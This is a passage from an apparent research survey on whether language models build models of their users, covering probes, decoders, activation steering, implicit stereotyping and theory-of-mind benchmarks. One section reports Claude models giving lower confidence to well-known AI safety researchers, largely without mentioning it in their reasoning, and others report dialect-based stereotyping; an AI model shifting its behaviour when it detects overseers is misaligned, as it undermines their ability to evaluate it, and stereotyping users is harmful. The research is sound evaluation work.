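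A probe that only matches the simple classifier gets 0, and one that recovers everything the input reveals gets 1. For a continuous quantity *T*, such as a city's latitude, Garg defines the floor as the share of *T*'s variance that the restricted description *O* can explain, 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*). The ceiling uses the same formula with the full input in place of *O*. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. The true ceiling for the user conversations is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, as if every conversation fully revealed the trait.

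| Trait | Always guessing the commonest class | Floor, with 95% interval | Reading probe | Control probe | *U*, reading | *U*, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

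The probes all do much better than guessing, but the reading probes score within the floor's margin of error and the control probes score below it. A probe can score below the floor because the network may discard details of the wording that the simple classifier can still use.

The values of *U* in the table need careful handling. With rounded figures, the reading probe for gender gives

*U* = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1.0 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

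Garg reports 0.27, calculated from the unrounded figures. Taken at face value, this would mean that the probe recovered about a quarter of what the wording left unexplained. But the floor is an estimate, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.94. *U* would be 0.05 / 0.11, or 0.45, if the floor were at the bottom of that interval, and 0 if it were at the top. The ceiling matters just as much. If the conversations revealed gender only 96% of the time, *U* would be 0.02 / 0.04, or 0.50.

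Dividing by a small number causes this instability. On a harder task, with a floor of 0.50 and a probe score of 0.75, *U* would be 0.50, and raising or lowering the floor by three points would only change it to 0.47 or 0.53. For age, where the headroom is about 0.02, a single percentage point of probe accuracy changes *U* by about 0.5. This is why a control probe that was 96% accurate had a *U* of −0.78. For these traits, Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison between the probe and the floor rather than on *U*.

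Garg also tested a classifier given only the user's turns. Its accuracy, 0.91 to 0.98, matched that of one given the whole conversation, so the user's messages were enough to identify the trait. Some of the cues reflected the chatbot writing the role-play more than the kind of person it was playing. When Garg trained the classifier on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

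The same method supports some other well-known probing results. In two of them, the probe found information that the wording of its training examples could not supply. Probes on Llama-2-70B predict the location of a named place with an *R*² of 0.91, compared with 0.61 from the spelling of the name, which gives a *U* of 0.77. In another study, truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a wording classifier trained on the same comparisons was at chance.

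### What the audit leaves open

Garg states that the user results do not show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. The role-players wrote their conversations to display the trait, so the simple classifier already scored close to perfect and the probes had almost no room to beat it. The results would have been much the same even if the model had a detailed and accurate picture of its user.

Two classifiers can also get equal scores from different information. If the wording classifier and the probe each get 92 of 100 users right but make their mistakes on different people, a classifier that used both could beat either one. Garg describes a version of *U* that accounts for this by replacing the probe's score with the score of a probe given both the activations and the surface description, and applied it to a network trained on the board game Othello. On the user conversations, this version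 would show whether the activations add anything to the counts, although the small headroom would still limit the answer.

The audit also does not undermine the steering results, because it only concerns what a probe can read. Shifting a model's activations along a direction can change its replies even if a word counter could have predicted the user's trait as well as the probe.

There is some evidence that probes can predict user traits from a model's activations better than a simple baseline can. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters generate about 275,000 messages each from users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They trained probes to predict whether the user was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The probes beat a classifier based on word counts at most layers in all three models. The models' own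 answers were much less informative. When the user asked for the model's impression of them, the answer matched the intended trait only 48 to 57% of the time, because the models nearly always gave a flattering one.

This floor could have been higher. Deas and McKeown note that messages from "incompetent" users often differ in style, such as misspellings and slang, which word counts capture poorly. A classifier that used strings of characters, as Garg's did, would pick up many of those differences and might have narrowed the gap. The probes also responded to dialect, in a way better described as stereotyping than as knowledge of the user. In Llama-3.1 8B, texts in African American Language received lower readings for competence, and slightly lower ones for warmth, than matched texts in the English typical of white Americans.

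Better data would have to break the link between the trait and the obvious wording, but the released conversations allow one modest test. A wording classifier trained on GPT-3.5's role-plays identifies gender in only 76% of Llama-2-Chat's, so a control probe trained and tested in the same way could beat it by up to 24 points. A probe score of 0.94 would be 18 points higher, giving a *U* of 0.18 / 0.24, or 0.75, which would be hard to explain by wording alone. This test would run Llama-2-Chat on its own writing, though, so researchers should repeat it with a model that wrote neither set.

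A more decisive test would use natural conversations with real people who report their own traits separately from the chat. Probes trained on artificial cues may not work on natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on messages like those they were trained on, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering what models inferred about users in natural conversations.

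The most informative messages would reveal the trait only through inference. Suppose a user writes in 2026 that they were in their first year at university when the Berlin Wall fell. The wall fell in 1989, so the user is probably in their mid-fifties. A classifier that had learned to recognise age from words like "homework" and "pension" would have little evidence of the user's age. Suppose another user writes that their mother was in her first year at university when the wall fell. The words are almost the same, but this user is probably much younger.

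Researchers could collect many such pairs, train control probes on unrelated conversations, and compare them with a text classifier trained on the same conversations. If the probes got both users' ages right, the network must have combined a historical date with an understanding of whom the sentence was about. If they gave both users the same age, they were probably responding to the university and the wall. The probes so far were trained on models of at most 24 billion parameters, and the largest models of late 2026 may well draw this inference more reliably. Only people with access to those models' activations can check whether the models infer the user's age before anyone asks for it.

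## Do a model's beliefs about a user change its answers?

Researchers usually check a probe against the user's true traits, but a model's wrong estimate of a trait can affect its answer as much as a right one. If a chatbot classifies a French user as Canadian, it may quote prices in Canadian dollars. A probe that correctly identified the user as French would not help explain that answer. To explain a chatbot's answers, researchers need to find out how it has classified the user, whether or not the classification is correct.

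In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) use the term "revealed belief" for what a model's answers assume about a trait of the user. They measure it with follow-up requests that don't mention the trait. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the answer assumes that the user lives in Japan. The language model *M* answers each follow-up *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ separately after the conversation *x*, giving *y*ᵢ = *M*([*x*; *z*ᵢ]). A second model judges which value of the trait each answer assumes, and these judgements are combined by averaging or majority vote to give the revealed belief, *A*_rev(*x*).

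Now suppose that someone has a method *Â* that is supposed to read the user model from the activations *h*. Choi and colleagues set two requirements for it:

- **Consistency:** what the method reads should match what the model's answers reveal, so *Â*(*h*(*x*)) = *A*_rev(*x*).
- **Control:** if an edit to the activations changes the reading to *a*′, the model's answers should then reveal *a*′ as well.

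Consistency corresponds to probing and control to steering. More than one representation can meet both requirements. Choi and colleagues accept that a model's "true" representation of a trait may not be well defined, and settle for predicting what the model will do, including after edits.

### A decoder for revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues used LatentQA, a technique in which one language model answers plain-English questions about another model's activations. Their decoder starts as a copy of the model under study, either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They insert the recorded activations at a row of question marks in the decoder's input, add a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and train the decoder to answer it.

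To make training examples, Choi and colleagues listed 80 traits, from gender to how often the user exercises. Language models then wrote system prompts that revealed a value of the trait, and user messages whose answers should depend on it. One system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. They kept an example only if the model's answer showed the intended assumption, and showed it more strongly than its answer without the system prompt. The comparison matters because models have default assumptions, such as that users are American. This left about 79,000 examples for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger one. The decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it couldn't read the trait off the system prompt.

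The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries who reported their own demographics. The decoder for the smaller model identified people's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on people's true gender did. If the 61% and 73% figures cover the same conversations, the decoder and the model agreed on the wrong gender in at least 12% of them.

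These results cover only conversations in which two follow-up requests, one for a Wikipedia-style information box and one for an obituary, revealed the same gender. Other requests were too biased to use. Requests for a story about the user, for example, almost always produced a female character. Choi and colleagues found no suitable requests for the larger model, or for traits other than gender. This is a general weakness of revealed beliefs, which depend partly on the question. An obituary also forces the model to assign the user a gender, which it may not have done while giving advice about credit card debt.

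For the larger model, Choi and colleagues could therefore check the decoder only against people's true gender. The decoder was right 47% of the time, while the model answered direct questions correctly 26% of the time in free-form replies and 6% in multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

The decoder is also a language model, so it could be inferring the trait rather than reading it from the activations. If a user mentions kimchi stew and the activations carry only the name of the dish, the decoder can still answer "South Korea". Because it began as a copy of the model under study, it would also tend to make the same mistakes. High consistency therefore can't show that the model had already drawn the conclusion, so the control tests matter.

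### Why reading was easier than steering

To test whether they could control the model's replies, Choi and colleagues adjusted its activations on short fictional self-descriptions in 20 small steps. Each step made the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer, such as "male" instead of "female". They then put the edited activations back into the model and looked at its replies. One version of the decoder read the residual stream only at layer 15 of the smaller model, about halfway up, and another read it at every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading traits, and both gave the new trait after the edits, but the model's own replies changed reliably only when the edits covered every layer.

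Part of the reason is probably that a network holds the same information in many places. One copy is enough to read the information. But by layer 15, attention has already carried some of it from the user's words to the tokens where the reply begins, and editing the user's words at that layer doesn't change those copies.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues also built a decoder that read every layer's keys and values, the vectors through which attention passes information between tokens. It read traits well, but steering with it worked about as badly as with the one-layer decoder. Another likely problem is that the procedure looks for any change that alters the decoder's answer, and many such changes may have no effect on the model.

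The one-layer decoder did much better on edits from a different source. Choi and colleagues identified the neurons that led the model to treat users as coming from France (14 neurons), India (26) or South Korea (8). As they turned up the "France" neurons, the model became more likely to enter France as the user's country, and both decoders tracked the change, although neither had been trained on edits of this kind. The user's text stayed the same, so the decoders were not just inferring the country from the text. The neurons could still represent France as a topic rather than the user being French.

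### The user in 128 numbers

Holmov and colleagues trained their method for steering from the start. Belief Self-Distillation uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and leaves the parameters of both unchanged. The teacher reads a conversation *c*. The student never sees it, and receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. A matrix **A** compresses the teacher's activations *h*_T, taken from one layer at the last token, into a user vector of 128 numbers:

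*v* = **A***h*_T(*c*).

A second matrix **B** then adds this vector to the student's activations at the same layer, replacing *h*_S with *h*_S + **B***v*. To find out what the student should answer, Holmov and colleagues put the same question to the model with the conversation in view. This gives a probability *b*(*k*) for each possible answer *k*. The student's own probabilities are *b̂*(*k*), and training adjusts only **A** and **B** to reduce the average of

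Σₖ *b*(*k*) ln[*b*(*k*) / *b̂*(*k*)]

over conversations and traits. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the conversation makes the model 80% confident that the user went to university, and the student, knowing nothing, gives 50%. The loss is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. The student can match the teacher on every conversation only if the 128 numbers carry the necessary information about the user.

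Holmov and colleagues applied the method to 13 traits, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI, using about 58,000 prompts and conversations. They steered the model from "male" to "female", for example, by adding the difference between the two groups' average user vectors. They then counted how often the model's answers about the user flipped.

| Model | Steering with the user vector | Steering with the full activations | Random direction |
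|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The improvement came mainly from **B** learning where to write the information so that the model would respond to it, rather than from compression. When Holmov and colleagues kept the user vector but replaced **B** with a random matrix of the same kind, steering got worse for 85 of the 86 changes they tried on Llama. Their method edits only one layer, so the need to edit every layer was a limitation of Choi and colleagues' decoders, not a general fact about Llama-3.1-8B.

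The edits were not very precise. Steering one trait on Llama also flipped 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits. Some spillover is reasonable, because a model that starts treating a user as wealthy should probably raise its estimate of their education. Holmov and colleagues do not separate sensible inferences like this from side effects.

The 78% figure also counts only answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, which the method was trained on, and not changes in advice. For open-ended writing, Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes and a different film recommendation. They also found that refusals varied with the user's inferred intent even when the request stayed the same. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Llama 2 13B, similarly found that the model's willingness to answer depended on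 the kind of person it took the user to be. The model also interpreted the same request more charitably for some perceived users, so a user model can affect what the model takes a question to mean as well as how it answers.

Holmov and colleagues' probes for explicit cues fell from about 0.99 to about 0.4 on natural conversations. Guessing would score about 0.34 on average, so almost nothing the probes had learned carried over. Probes trained on the natural beliefs scored about 0.7. A direction that represents "the user said that she is a woman" may therefore differ from the one that represents "the user is probably a woman".

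### What models assume but don't mention

A model can make an assumption about a user that affects its answers but that it doesn't state when asked. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 14,000 templated conversations in which simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When the users mentioned things stereotypically associated with Asian people, such as miso soup, probes on Gemma classified 98.8% of them as Asian by the end of the conversation, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. But when users asked directly about their own demographics, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked after one of the stereotyped conversations for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote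 about Korean street food and K-pop.

The same study found that replacing an assumption was easier than removing it. When users stated their own group and then mentioned things associated with another, steering the model towards the stated group made it the most likely group in more than 77% of conversations. For users who had not stated a group, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards a "no information" class, but the answers to indirect requests generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

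These results don't show that the model first infers a demographic group and then uses it. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) looked more closely at how cues affect answers. They asked five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to recommend films after pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained demographic cues. Larger changes in the models' activations went with larger changes in their recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. In the three smaller models, they then removed the activation direction associated with a cue. This often reduced the cue's effect more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, and that instruction sometimes backfired on Mistral-7B.

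However, Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models inferred who the user was. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, may get films about Black families because the model inferred their race or because the films suit the topic. Removing the trace in the activations would change the recommendations either way.

In real conversations, the topic seems to matter more to a model's answers than the demographic group it infers for the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and medicine to conversations from PRISM and a second collection, and had Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answer them. Where demographic groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, while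 the difference between individual conversations could reach $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the answers. For example, whether someone had been discussing job hunting or travel predicted the recommended salary better than their age or gender did.

The models were also poor at inferring users' traits. Kimi K2.6, a larger open model, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. Linear probes on Llama and Gemma did slightly better than this baseline in some of the later layers.

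Models may still take the user into account. A user model includes more than demographic groups, and Holmov and colleagues found that traits such as trust in AI were easier to steer than demographic ones. A topic can also reveal something that matters more than gender, such as that the user is between jobs. We can't tell from the statistical analysis whether job hunting affected the salary because the model estimated the person's situation or because the earlier text was about jobs.

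### When frontier models use what they infer

For the leading commercial models, the evidence comes only from their answers. Informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in 2026 showed that they still had strong stereotypes but often didn't apply them to users. In stories, the models gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for budgeting help, both got a plan based on $4,000 a month.

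In another of these tests, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating their apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When it had to estimate their current incomes, it put the first at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second at around $85,000. Its salary recommendations differed by only about 2%, even though its income estimates differed about tenfold. Claude showed the same general pattern, while GPT declined to name a figure.

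Inferred traits had more influence on matters of taste. The models were more likely to suggest romance when a user asked for a book with a cheerful greeting and emojis in the message, and science fiction or thrillers when the request was blunt. They also tended to describe the cheerful user as probably a woman. This may be because post-training discourages models from using such inferences where doing so would look like discrimination, but allows it where it would look like personalisation.

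Parts of this have simpler explanations. Someone's current income is a poor guide to what a particular job should pay, so a good adviser might ignore it too. Emojis can suggest a taste for light reading whatever the user's gender. The models also estimated income only when asked, after giving the salary advice, so they may not have computed it earlier. Still, the results show that we can't tell from a model's ability to infer a trait whether the trait will affect a given answer.

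A larger study, *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), tested how Claude models behave when given the user's identity. It used 280 identities: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities and ordinary members of the public. Most tests ran in Claude Code, a programming assistant that already passes the user's email address to the model, and the researchers usually added a note with the user's name and job. The tasks were unrelated to the user. In one, the model chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would really act that way.

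Claude Sonnet 5 reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence on average to well-known AI figures than to ordinary users. It was also slightly less confident that it could solve hard problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers a little more harshly. Some individuals had much larger effects. Confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Of 24 models from several developers, 22 reported less confidence to her than to ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

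In the main tests, the models' written reasoning referred to the user's identity in only 0.84% of the trials that Zhong and colleagues checked, although the researchers could sometimes see only a summary of that reasoning. With reasoning turned off, well-known AI figures still had 80 to 83% of their average effect on confidence. Earlier models mentioned the user more often. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with less than 3% for the newest Claude and GPT models in the study. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

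A model could behave this way because it predicts that a safety researcher will challenge an overconfident claim. It could also have learned to associate certain names with texts about the failings of AI models, and so hedge more when those names appear. Because most of the effect remains without written reasoning, any prediction of the researcher's reaction would have to be in the activations.

### Why an edited trait fits both hypotheses

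Of the five criteria, these experiments bear most directly on whether a language model uses its model of the user. In open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, editing activations while keeping the input text the same changes what the model assumes about the user and sometimes what it recommends. Most of the traits, such as gender and income, are not beliefs about the world, so these experiments can't show whether a model keeps the user's beliefs separate from its own. *Reading Between the Prompts* tracked the models' estimates over six rounds, but mostly tested whether they retained a trait, not whether they revised an estimate when the user learned something.

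Steering should work whether a model summarises its user or simulates them. Suppose a model summarises the user as a novice and has learned in training to give novices simple explanations. If a researcher changes the estimate to "expert", the explanation becomes more technical. Now suppose the model simulates the user instead. It predicts the user's reaction *g*(*T*(*z*, *a*)) to each of several draft replies *a* and chooses the draft with the best one. Changing "novice" to "expert" in the state *z* changes those predictions. The model now predicts that the simple draft would bore the user, so it chooses the technical one. The edit and the answer are the same in both cases, so the 128 numbers in Holmov and colleagues' user vector could be either a summary or the current state of a simulation.

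Another finding by Holmov and colleagues suggests that the vector is fairly crude. Of the 13 traits, the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance for errors and style of interaction lay along almost the same direction. The average cosine similarity between these four directions was 0.91, where 1 means identical. But someone can be hostile and mean no harm, or trust AI in general and have no patience with its mistakes. A model that put all four traits on one scale would struggle to tell such people apart, and struggle even more to predict how each would react. However, these directions, measured in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, are averages over many users, so they may hide differences between individuals.

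Researchers could learn more by testing how an edit changes the user's next message as well as the assistant's reply. They could edit the vector to represent the user as impatient, add either a long or a short assistant reply to the conversation, and let the model continue as the user. If the edit made complaints more likely after the long reply but not after the short one, the vector would be supplying information that the model can use to predict reactions. If the edit changed only the assistant's style, the vector would look more like a summary. Even the first result wouldn't show that the model predicts reactions before it replies, because the researchers would have written the reply themselves and prompted the model for the reaction.

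## What do theory-of-mind tests show?

Researchers have borrowed tests from developmental psychology to find out whether a model can distinguish someone's beliefs from the facts. The model usually reads about people instead of talking to them, so the results show what models can work out about a character when asked, and only indirectly what they work out about a user.

### The false-belief task

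Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task for children in 1983. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) use a typical story in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. David and Marta come home with wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out buying snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge to cool. When David comes back and wants the wine, where will he look?

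David will look for the wine in the garage, because he didn't see Marta move it to the fridge. A reader who ignores his point of view will say he'll look in the fridge. If David had watched Marta move the wine, readers would say the fridge whether or not they considered his point of view, so the test can only tell them apart when his belief is false. Researchers use the true-belief version as a control. Children usually begin to pass the false-belief version at about age four.

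The task tests whether a model separates someone else's beliefs from its own. The model must also predict what David will do next, but it can do this without simulating him. It needs only a summary of where each character last saw the wine and the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

### The dispute over altered stories

The psychologist Michal Kosinski compared 11 language models with children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa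 and Ullman, 2025).

Tomer Ullman responded in 2023 by making small changes to such stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, still predicted that Sam would expect chocolate.

Models might fail here because they don't understand transparency. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found that models did significantly better when the story spelled out inferences that people usually make for themselves.

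Later models pass most alterations of this kind. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since the published ones might have appeared in training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, all reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. None of them could reliably handle two alterations, one that made the container transparent and one that put the object on top of something instead of inside it. In a story of the second kind, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer is that Adu will come home and see the flower on the suitcase, but this is debatable, because someone who expects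 a flower on the chest may well look there first.

On the other alterations, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned in writing and 70% when it didn't. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at using abilities they already have. They used only two stories for each alteration, so the exact percentages mean little.

Some reasoning models seem to have learned to expect false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a larger set of paraphrased stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o1-preview was right on 100% of the false-belief stories but only 36% of the true-belief ones, and o3-mini at its highest effort setting scored 99.5% and 28.5%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in writing first, did worse on the false-belief stories (38.5%) than on the true-belief ones (80.5%). A model that always named the object's original location would get every false-belief story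 right without considering what anyone had seen.

### How the ability develops in training

Rivière and colleagues looked at when this ability appears, using two families of open models, Olmo2 and Pythia, whose developers published copies saved during training. They gave the models 192 short passages that ended just before the location, and compared the probabilities of the two places:

log₂[*p*(garage) / *p*(fridge)].

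A positive value means that the model favours the garage, which is correct if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

Neither model size nor the amount of training was enough by itself to improve performance. Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved, and only late in pretraining. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size.

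A model could also fail because it hasn't followed the story. To control for this, Rivière and colleagues asked about plain facts, such as where the object was at the start and who moved it. Olmo2 13B generally learned to answer these questions earlier than the belief questions, and more accurately. We would expect this order if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events.

However, the model made odd mistakes about the story. It could say where the wine was at the start, but it tended to name Marta instead of David when asked who had put it there. It also did badly with Marta's own beliefs. Given the words "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although she had just moved the wine to the fridge herself. This error was stronger when David had a false belief, as if the model were confusing his belief with hers.

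The word "thinks" accounts for part of this. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo2 13B passed the false-belief stories only if the last sentence said what David "thinks". If the last sentence instead had David going to get the wine, the model did worse than chance. "Thinks" also pushed it towards the wrong answer when David's belief was true. Writers often choose "thinks" over "knows" when a belief is doubtful, so a model trained to predict text could learn the association without working out what David saw. Post-training improved the model's answers to false-belief stories without "thinks", but the word still pushed it towards the wrong answer in true-belief stories.

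Olmo2 13B was among the best of the 41 open models tested in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). It is still far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may not make the same mistakes.

### From naming a belief to predicting behaviour

A chatbot that simulated its user would have to work out what follows from the user's beliefs. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this step with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. Words such as "sees" and "believes" don't appear, so the model has to realise for itself that Mary can't see into the can. It then answers three questions, each with two options:

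- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

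Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o's 15.3% on the last question reflects a consistent mistake. It judges Mary as if she knew about the mould. The question could be ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whatever Mary knows, but when Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with three of the models, none scored above 30%. People's scores on 50 of the stories dropped much less from the first question to the other two.

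The models could often make the prediction once the prompt included their own answer about the character's awareness. When Gu and colleagues added this answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, while GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the neighbour's safety and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

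In the notation of the first section, the answer to the awareness question is part of the state *z*, and the answer to the behaviour question is *g*(*z*), what a person in that state will do. The results with the reminder show that these models could often compute *g* when *z* was written out, but they didn't reliably use *z* without the reminder. A chatbot might similarly identify its user correctly as a beginner and still predict reactions that only an expert would have.

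The newest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap, at least in 2025 models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason first. The reasoning models did better on one broad collection of theory-of-mind questions but worse on questions about conversations. Results were mixed on stories with up to four layers of belief (what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks, and so on), where o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest.

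Gong and colleagues conclude that thinking for too long harms performance, but their output limit may have contributed to this result. They limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could, and DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on the layered stories clustered in responses of roughly that length (8,000 to 10,000 characters). Some of these responses may have been cut off before they were finished.

### Following who knows what in a conversation

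Chatbots have to follow beliefs through conversations, where people rarely announce what they know. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark, uses small talk in which someone leaves, the others share some news, and the person comes back. The model has to say what the person who left believes about the news, and list everyone who has access to it and everyone who could answer a question about it. The strictest measure gives credit only if the model answers every question about the same piece of information correctly.

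The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3% on this measure. In an informal 2026 rerun using a fifth of the original question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The graduate students in the original study scored 87.5%. The rerun used a language model to grade the answers, so comparisons with the 2023 figures are approximate.

The models did much better when they chose between two descriptions of a belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something. The students did about equally well on both. If a model kept a single record of who had heard what, it could answer both kinds of question from it. But a list is also easier to get wrong, because one missing name makes the whole answer wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 once assumed that a latecomer knew a story told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people out unless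 the conversation explicitly confirmed what they had learned.

Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, who had heard about his family's New Year tradition. The model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he thinks she doesn't, because Nina wasn't there.

### Forecasting real dialogue

DialToM, the test by Yadav and colleagues from the first section, comes closer to testing whether a model can simulate what a person will do next. Its conversations come from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity. In one task, models read part of a conversation and identified what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how much they trusted the other person. GPT-5 was right 93 to 95% of the time. But when it was given only a description of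 the speaker's mental state and had to pick out how the dialogue continued, it scored 15 to 17%, compared with about 83% for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5 did worse than guessing because the wrong options closely resembled the real continuation. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 95% on counselling, 92% on emotional support and 62% on persuasion. It could match a mental state to a broadly suitable conversation, but it couldn't tell which of several similar conversations that state would produce. A chatbot would need to make that finer distinction to choose between two drafts of a reply.

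Gemini 3 Pro's result is the best evidence here that a language model can make such forecasts. To check that it hadn't memorised the answers, Yadav and colleagues gave it contradictory descriptions and added "none of the above" as an option. It chose that option 80 to 95% of the time. But Mistral 24B, which had scored only 5 to 8% on the main task, chose it at least 97% of the time, so passing this check doesn't require any skill at forecasting.

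They also gave Gemini's written reasoning to Mistral 24B, after masking references to the answer options. Mistral's accuracy on the counselling dialogues rose from 6% to 60%, while GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. Gemini's reasoning evidently contained something useful, but it still eliminated the options one by one, so it may have revealed some of the answers.

It is hard to say how people compare with models. On a sample of 20 forecasting questions, a professional counsellor got 100% and an expert among the paper's authors got 80%, the same as Gemini. Untrained people didn't attempt forecasting, and they scored only 24 to 32% on identifying mental states, where guessing gives 25%. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores to specialised dialogue and lapses in concentration. The questions may also require a kind of close reading that people don't need to understand each other.

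DialToM also leaves out the update rule *T*. The models received a finished description of the speaker's state and never had to predict how different replies would change that state. Tests in which a model plans how to change someone's belief come closer to testing *T*.

### The same answer by different routes

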